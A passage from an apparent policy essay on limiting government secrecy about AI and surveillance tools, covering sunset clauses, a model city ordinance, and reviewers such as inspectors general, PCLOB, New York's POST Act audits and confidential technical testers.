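A legislature can set an expiration date for the exemption itself. Florida has done this since the 1980s. Under the Open Government Sunset Review Act, as printed in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), a new or substantially amended exemption expires on October 2 of the fifth year after its enactment unless the legislature re-enacts it. The rule covers meetings as well as records, so it can apply to an exemption that allows a closed meeting on cybersecurity. It doesn't cover exemptions that federal law requires or that apply only to the legislature or the courts.

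With an expiry date, the people who want secrecy must act to keep it. If Washington had Florida's rule, its plate reader exemption would lapse in October 2031, and legislators would have several years of annual reports to read before deciding whether to keep the exemption. They could ask how many researchers had used the research exception and whether agencies had released their logs. A lapse would also do limited damage, because agencies must erase most plate data after 21 days.

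Figures for how often Florida's exemptions lapse are hard to find. WUFT (2025), a public broadcaster, describes several that the legislature renewed in time for October 2025, including one for applications by companies that test new financial products. This is weak evidence that most exemptions survive, since a list of renewals leaves out any that lapsed. But there are other reasons to expect that most do. Agencies that rely on an exemption will defend it, and the people who might have used the records often don't know what they are missing. Florida also requires a two-thirds vote to create an exemption but only an ordinary majority to renew one unchanged. The legislature could show how often exemptions lapse by publishing how many it renewed, narrowed and dropped each year.

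Even if few exemptions lapse, the review may persuade legislators to narrow some of them. A local council can make this kind of review more effective by requiring officials to bring evidence. For a fraud-scoring tool, that might be a monthly count of claimants who changed their deposits after a leak, or an admission that nobody has seen any claimants do so.

### A clause for the example city

The example city can't create an exemption from state law, but it can usually withhold less than an existing one allows. Its council could adopt the ordinance below to limit what staff withhold about the fraud-scoring tool. A state legislature could adapt the same text as an exemption. The text covers only secrecy meant to prevent fraud or intrusion, so privacy law still protects claimants' files and the supplier can still claim its trade secrets.

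> **1. What is secret.** To prevent fraud or intrusion, the city may withhold only:
>
> (a) the two inputs that describe patterns of bank deposits, and investigators' methods for checking hidden income;
>
> (b) the location of an unrepaired security flaw and the steps for exploiting it;
>
> (c) the exact words or data that still mislead the model.
>
> **2. The harm.** The city may withhold an item under (a) or (c) only if its release would help people get benefits they are not entitled to, and under (b) only if its release would help someone enter, change or disable the system. The city must give its reasons in writing.
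>
> **3. What stays public.** The city must publish the tool's purpose, supplier and total price; all other inputs; the rule for referring cases; the number of people referred and confirmed, including by group; and the number, severity and repair dates of security flaws. On request, it must release the log of who used the tool and why, without claimants' details. The city may not withhold a total or an error rate just because staff calculated it from secret information.
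>
> **4. When secrecy ends.** Secrecy under (a) ends when the city stops using the input or method, or after two years, whichever comes first. The council may renew it for two years at a public meeting, after staff present evidence of the harm. Secrecy under (b) ends when the city's security officer confirms the repair. If the flaw is still unrepaired 90 days after the city learns of it, the city must switch off the affected part of the system unless the council votes in public for one extension of 30 days. Staff must test items under (c) every six months and release those that no longer work.
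>
> **5. Incidents.** The supplier must telephone the city's security officer within 24 hours of learning that anyone, or any AI agent, has entered the system without permission. It may send details later. The city must tell the people affected without delay, and publish a short account when it has repaired the flaw or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The account may leave out anything that section 1 protects.
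>
> **6. Expiry.** Sections 1 and 2 expire after five years unless the council adopts them again. If they expire, the city may not withhold information about the tool to prevent fraud or intrusion.

The last sentence of section 3 is there because of the wording in Georgia and Illinois. Without that sentence, a cautious clerk could argue that the number of people the tool flagged reveals something about the deposit inputs, and withhold that number, which residents need most.

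Under section 6, if the council forgot to renew the clause, the city would have to release the deposit inputs, and perhaps the details of an open flaw, to anyone who asked. The clerk can prevent this by putting the renewal on the agenda six months early. A state legislature that worried more about such a mistake could limit the expiry to section 1(a), since details of an open flaw can do much more damage in a week than a list of deposit patterns.

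The 24-hour rule in section 5 depends on someone answering the phone. The city should put a staffed number in the contract and call it twice a year to check that someone answers, because an inbox that staff read once a day delayed Services Australia by a day and a half.

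## Review by people who may see what the public may not

The example city's ordinance lets staff withhold two deposit inputs, the details of open flaws, and little else. Residents can't check that staff have followed the ordinance, so someone outside the benefits office has to read the secret material for them. This review is the middle part of partial closure, in which some information is public, some goes only to authorised reviewers, and some is released later.

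A reviewer's value depends on whether she sees everything, understands it, is independent of the agency, and can publish her findings or block an agency action. The table gives rough answers for the main kinds of reviewer in the United States.

| Reviewer | Sees everything? | Understands it? | Independent? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in a records case | The disputed records, if she asks for them | The law, seldom the software | Yes | Can order release |
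| Security-cleared adviser to the surveillance court | What the court considers relevant | The law, mostly | Yes | Can only argue |
| Inspector general | Nearly everything in one agency | With the right staff | Partly | Can publish and recommend |
| Public auditor | Most records | With the right staff | Yes | Can publish and recommend |
| Intelligence committee | What agencies report to it | Few technical staff | Yes | Can change laws and budgets, but seldom publishes |
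| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programs | With the right staff | Not securely | Can publish and recommend |
| City surveillance commission | What the police write down | Varies | Mostly | Advises the council before it votes |
| Outside technical tester | What the contract allows | Yes | Depends on who pays | What the contract allows |

### Judges who read the records

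A judge in a FOIA case can read the withheld records privately, which lawyers call in camera review. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not use it to check whether an agency had classified a document properly. Congress changed the law to allow this the next year, over President Ford's veto.

Judges may inspect the records privately, but they often don't when an agency's written explanation is detailed and nothing contradicts it. A judge who does inspect them does so without the requester, who might have known that a blacked-out passage was already on a public website.

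A judge needs no technical training to resolve some disputes about AI. Anyone who read the White House's seven-page framework could tell whether its headings merely repeat the published order. A list of 315 model inputs is harder to assess, because the judge would have to know which ones a claimant could easily change and how much each one affects the score. In a lawsuit over records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, the trial judge appointed a lawyer with a security clearance to study a sample of the documents for him. The D.C. Circuit allowed the appointment in 1988 over the government's objection. A judge could likewise appoint a computer scientist with a clearance to help assess model inputs.

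### Cleared lawyers in the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, and for most of its history it heard only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused 11 of about 34,000 applications, and critics took this as a sign that the government had captured it. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24 percent of the matters submitted over three months. Both figures can be right, because an application that the court sends back and then approves counts as an approval.

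Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, and it must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2018 these advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching Americans' messages were too loose, partly because agents did not have to record why they expected a search to find anything useful. The court agreed, an appeals court upheld most of its reasoning in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

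An outside lawyer advising the court can expose a weak legal argument but can do much less about a false fact. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, and no outside lawyer took part. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An outside lawyer would have read the same applications and might well have believed them too. The inspector general's staff found the errors because they could compare the applications with the FBI's own files.

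### Inspectors general and public auditors

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. After the Page case, the Justice Department's inspector general examined 29 other surveillance applications to see whether the problem was more widespread. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them. His staff found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25.

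The same method would work for a scoring tool. A reviewer could check a sample of flagged claims to see whether the facts the tool used match the documents in each claimant's file. She could find errors, such as scores based on another person's income, without understanding the model.

Inspectors general are only partly independent, because the President can remove those at the large departments. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken a law requiring him to give Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

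Public auditors usually work for the legislature, which makes it harder for an agency to get rid of them. They also tend to examine many tools at once. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that federal law-enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches without requiring staff to train in the technology. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms, including one that the police used, and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Both offices published their results, but neither could order an agency to stop using a tool.

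### Legislators who know but can't say

The intelligence committees of Congress can cut an agency's budget or change the law it works under, but their members often can't tell voters why. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, asked the Director of National Intelligence at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. The director, James Clapper, said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the agency's bulk collection of phone records but couldn't contradict him without revealing a secret. The public learned about the collection that June from documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

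A reviewer in Wyden's position needs a lawful way to correct a false public statement without revealing secret details. Otherwise officials can mislead the public even when reviewers know the statement is false.

### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks (Office of Senator Wyden, 2025). Its members can read classified material about surveillance programs and publish their conclusions. In 2014 the board reported that the bulk phone-records program lacked a sound legal basis, and that it could find no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Few reviewers can point to a comparable result, although Snowden's leak had already made the program a political issue.

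The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In early 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, which left one member, the Republican Beth Williams. Two of the three sued. In May Judge Walton, the former head of the surveillance court, ruled that their dismissals were void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The government appealed, and on July 1 the D.C. Circuit suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

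The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*), which makes the board members' case much harder to win. In November, James was still urging the court to side with them (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). A victory would probably come too late for one of the two, Edward Felten, because Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) would have let him stay until January 29, 2026, at the latest.

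The board still publishes staff reports. One from April 2026 praised Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. This collection also picks up messages from Americans, and the FBI searched the data for information about Americans 7,413 times in 2025, down from more than 57,000 in 2023. The report said the drop might reflect hesitation that could cause agents to miss threats. Jake Laperruque, a civil-liberties advocate, called it "not a real PCLOB report" but "a BethCLOB report", combining the board's initials with the name of its only member. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the board answered that its members had approved rules for such reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

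A later staff report is some evidence against the charge that the board now simply supports the agencies. According to the summary on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, it found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and does little to direct resources. But the board now has only one member, so nobody can write a dissent. When it had several, readers who couldn't see the classified evidence could at least learn that two people who had seen it disagreed.

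### AI inside secret agencies

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, examines the hardest cases in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. National security agencies are already a black box to the public because their work is secret. Many AI systems are a second black box because even the people who use them can't fully explain their results. An analyst might therefore recommend a target based on a score she doesn't understand, in an operation no outsider knows about.

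Reviewers who can see classified information are still less effective when they can't tell how an AI model reached its output. A cleared lawyer can ask an analyst why she suspected someone and judge whether the answer is good enough. If the analyst relied on a high score from a model, the lawyer needs the model's test results and has to know whether the tests resembled the conditions in which the agency uses the model. Judges already defer heavily to agencies on national security, and they are likely to defer even more when the evidence is technical.

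Deeks has suggested that Congress borrow from its law on covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. Under that law, the President must approve each operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. A similar law for the riskiest uses of AI would require a senior official to sign off on a decision that might otherwise go unnoticed in a software purchase. The committees would also learn which systems to ask about. But being notified would not give them a veto, and their members would still need staff who can tell a good test from a poor one.

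She also considers checks from outside the usual overseers. An allied government can refuse to share intelligence with a system it distrusts, a technology company can refuse to sell one, and an employee can report wrongdoing. These checks could matter because allies and suppliers sometimes know more about a system than Congress does. But they are unreliable because an ally cares mostly about its own citizens and a company wants more contracts.

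A city's benefits office has far less excuse than a security agency for secrecy or for using AI that is hard to understand. It has no agents abroad to protect, and it can choose a simpler tool.

### Cities that review surveillance tools before buying them

Local police departments buy much of the surveillance technology that Americans encounter, such as the plate readers in Washington State. Some cities require the police to justify a tool in public before they acquire it. Typically, the police write a policy for the tool's use and an impact report that describes the tool, its cost and its likely effects on civil liberties. A commission of residents reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the elected council votes. The police then report each year on how they used the tool.

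Oakland, California, has one of the oldest of these commissions. It grew out of protests in 2013 and 2014 against a plan for a citywide surveillance centre, which the council cut back to cover only the port. The city created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 and passed a full surveillance ordinance in 2018. The mayor and the eight council members each choose one commissioner, so no single politician controls it. The city later banned its police from using facial recognition and predictive policing software.

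The council can reject the commission's advice. In October 2025 the commission advised it to reject a larger contract for Flock's cameras. In December the council voted seven to one to approve a contract of about $2.25 million, with some added conditions on how the police may share the data.

San Diego adopted its system after officials had installed thousands of streetlights with cameras. The city had presented them mainly as a way to save energy and study traffic, and many residents and council members learned only later that the police were using the video. The council passed a surveillance ordinance in 2022 and set up a Privacy Advisory Board. The next year the board advised against a police plan for 500 streetlight cameras with license plate readers, but the council approved it. The ordinance also required reviews of the hundreds of tools the city already owned, far more than the board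 and staff could handle in the time allowed. The council extended the deadline and in 2024 narrowed the range of tools that need review.

Critics can fairly say that councils ignore these commissions when the police want something badly enough, though a commission's job is to advise, and elected councillors should make the final decision. Even so, councillors in both cities had to vote in public with a written objection in front of them, which an ordinary purchase would not have required. The review may also change or discourage proposals before any vote, but this is hard to measure without a yearly count of the tools each commission reviewed, changed and opposed, which a city could easily publish.

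These commissions are also weak in disputes about secrecy because they mostly read the same documents as the public. If the police leave a capability out of an impact report, the commissioners may never learn of it.

### New York's inspector general and the police

By contrast, New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies, and an inspector general for the police to audit those policies every year. The Act gives nobody a vote on what the police buy. According to the NYPD's *POST Act* page, the department posts a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new technology, but when it acquires an "enhancement", it only adds to an existing policy.

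People argued about that word for years. The inspector general's first audit, in 2022, found that the department had "largely complied" with the Act but needed to explain more clearly how it used each technology. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* notes that the department's approach could let it deploy something new, such as its Digidog robot, without informing City Hall. City & State (2024) reports that the department maintained its new tools were merely enhancements of technologies it had already disclosed.

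The second audit, published in 2024, tested that defence on five tools: Digidog, a security robot called K5, a GPS tracker that officers attach to vehicles, a mobile fingerprint scanner and an augmented-reality phone app. The department had not written a new policy for any of them. The inspector general found that Digidog needed its own policy. The inspector general agreed that the other four were enhancements, but found that the additions describing them left out information the Act required. The New York City Department of Investigation, which houses the inspector general, warned again that putting several technologies into one policy can limit what the public learns. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants, went further and said that the police were still breaking the law.

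The third audit, the New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Assessing NYPD's Compliance with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act*, covered drones. The published policy did not fully disclose what the drones could do. amNewYork lists mapping, communications and a device for smashing glass among the missing capabilities. An outsider would have had trouble discovering these omissions from the policy alone, which is the best argument for a reviewer with access to nonpublic information.

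The audits changed little for several years. The NYPD's responses to the 15 recommendations made in 2022 show when that ended. The figures come from the New York City Department of Investigation's *OIG-NYPD Issues Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026).

| Status of the 15 recommendations | Before the 2026 review | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 0 | 6 |
| Partially implemented | 0 | 3 |
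| Accepted in principle | 2 | 2 |
| Under consideration | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected | 11 | 3 |

The city council had amended the POST Act in May 2025 to require a policy for every new and distinct technology, an internal record of the data that police share with outsiders, and audits of facial recognition. The department rewrote all its policies by February 4, 2026. The council wrote several of the rejected recommendations into law, and the police then followed them. The inspector general could not force the change, but the council learned from her audits what to fix.

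Across all subjects since 2015, the police department has fully implemented 159 of 275 recommendations (58 percent) and rejected 47 (17 percent). These totals count a small correction to a web page the same as a change to a database of suspected gang members, so the refusals themselves are more informative. The police still won't routinely give the inspector general the data access and retention terms in their contracts with surveillance suppliers, although she reports that they provided everything she requested for her current investigations. They also rejected a written policy of generally telling people who file a records request whether they are in the gang database. They agreed to give her a random sample of that database's records each year, including records about children, so someone outside the department can now check entries that the people in them can't see.

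The inspector general also has too little staff for the whole job. Jocelyn Strauber, then the city's investigations commissioner, told the council in February 2025 that auditing all the department's surveillance technology every year was not feasible, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits* (2025). Her office instead picks the tools that most concern the public. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it passes over tools the public has never heard of. Auditing one or two randomly chosen tools each year as well would help, as long as the list of tools is complete. The inspector general relies on the police for updates to that list, and they have reported no newly acquired technology.

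### Technical testers bound by confidentiality

Most of these reviewers are lawyers, investigators or volunteers. An agency can add technical knowledge by letting an outside expert test the system under a nondisclosure agreement. The expert's results depend on the data she gets, and the obvious compromise between protecting privacy and giving her access can mislead her.

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models they had built. One predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted who had public health insurance in New York. They measured each model's racial disparities with good data, then gave simulated auditors worse data and compared the results.

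Small samples of individual records could mislead the auditor. The parole model was about seven percentage points more likely to label Black people as future reoffenders than white people. But more than a tenth of the 1,000-record samples, and a quarter of the 500-record samples, made it look as if the model disadvantaged white people. Removing one important input from the data before running the model could also mislead the auditor. An agency could provide a small sample or remove an input in good faith, to protect privacy.

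Tables of totals worked much better. The auditor received only the number of right and wrong predictions for each group, with a little random noise added to every number so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was in the data. In the method they used, the size of the noise follows a simple rule:

> Average change to each number = 1 ÷ privacy setting

At a setting of 0.5, each number moves by two people on average, and even an audit of 1,000 people was very unlikely to reach the wrong conclusion. At 0.05, which protects privacy more, each number moves by 20 on average, so the audit needed more than 5,000 people. The simulations covered only two datasets and one fairly simple question, but the approach has worked in a real dispute. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used tables like these, without any access to the model, to investigate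 a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits. Its findings then served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

A small sample can mislead a tester, as the example city's figures show. If the city gave her a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 files, there would be about a one in six chance that it would show a higher error rate for men, although the tool is wrong more often about women. The city should therefore give her counts from all 1,000 cases or let her work with the full files in its office.

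Totals can't show why a gap exists. A tester needs the model and its inputs to find out, and a contract that lets her report what she finds. The British watchdog that inspected DWP's advances model in private could rule out nationality as a risk factor, but readers still didn't learn why the model flagged foreigners more often. A tester whom the supplier pays and can silence is of little use to the public, however skilled she is. The contract should list the details she must keep secret and let her publish everything else.

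### A review for the example city

The example city needs a reviewer with the same access as the New York inspector general, and an automatic consequence if officials do nothing. The AI review committee can't do all of the work because it has to meet in public and one of its seven members, the technology director, helped choose the tool. The city attorney can't do it either, because he approved the redactions that the reviewer would have to check.

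The city could give the work to its auditor, who answers to the council. She serves a fixed term, and the council can remove her only by a two-thirds vote in public, with written reasons. If the post is empty for more than 60 days, the county auditor takes over, so nobody can end the review by leaving it empty. A small town could share an auditor with its neighbours. The auditor hires an outside tester with money the city sets aside from the tool's budget, so the supplier doesn't choose or pay the tester.

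| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Auditor and tester | The full test report, the security annex, the model, all inputs, claimants' files and the restricted register |
| Councillors | The public summary; security details in a lawful closed session, if they need them to decide |
| AI review committee | The public summary and the released part of the report |
| Residents | The same as the committee |

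The review runs to a timetable:

1. **Day 0.** The company that tests the tool sends its report to the auditor and the benefits office at the same moment, so that the office can't edit it first.
2. **Day 20.** The auditor shows the office a draft of her public summary. The office can correct mistakes, and can ask her to remove words only if the ordinance allows the city to withhold them.
3. **Day 30.** She publishes the summary. If the security officer says that a passage would expose an open flaw, she holds it back until the repair and says that she has done so.
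4. **Day 45.** The office accepts each recommendation, with a date for finishing the work, or refuses it publicly with reasons.
5. **Day 75.** If the office has refused a recommendation, missed a date or not replied, the council votes in public on what to do. If it doesn't vote, the tool stops choosing claims, and staff pick them at random until it does.

The problem in Finding S-1 must be repaired sooner than this timetable allows, so the repair deadlines in the contract and the ordinance still apply. The auditor's job is to have the tester confirm the repair rather than rely on the supplier's word.

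The automatic stop gives the auditor a lot of influence, and she may be wrong, but the council can overrule her at any meeting if it does so in public. Stopping is also fairly safe here, because random checks would catch less fraud for a few weeks but wouldn't take away anyone's benefit. Stopping would be a poor default for a model that controls a water plant, where the city should instead require a switch to manual control that staff have already practised.

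The auditor also checks the register against the city's software payments, because departments write the register themselves and will leave out anything they forgot or didn't want to mention. She reads the reasons for every secret entry and confirms the published count. If an official's public statement contradicts the secret records, she must announce that the statement is wrong, without giving the details.

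Her summary might look like this, with invented findings:

> **Fraud-scoring tool: the auditor's public summary**
>
> We asked for 14 documents and received 13. The supplier refused to give us its test results from other cities, so we have not relied on its claims about them. The tool referred 1,000 people last year, and 590 of them had done nothing wrong. It was wrong about 62 percent of the women and 56 percent of the men. If the tool were equally accurate for both, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one year in 20, so we recommend a second test within six months. We checked 100 referred claims against their documents and found that the tool had used out-of-date income in seven. We recommend that staff update income before each run. The supplier has repaired security finding S-1, and the same attack failed when our tester tried it again. The city withholds two of the tool's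 inputs. We agree about one, but the other appears on the city's own application form, so we recommend releasing it. The city reported 23 AI systems for its register, including one that is completely secret. We found payments for two more, which the parks and housing departments had not reported. The benefits office must answer our recommendations about the tool within 15 days. If it refuses any of them, the council will vote in public.
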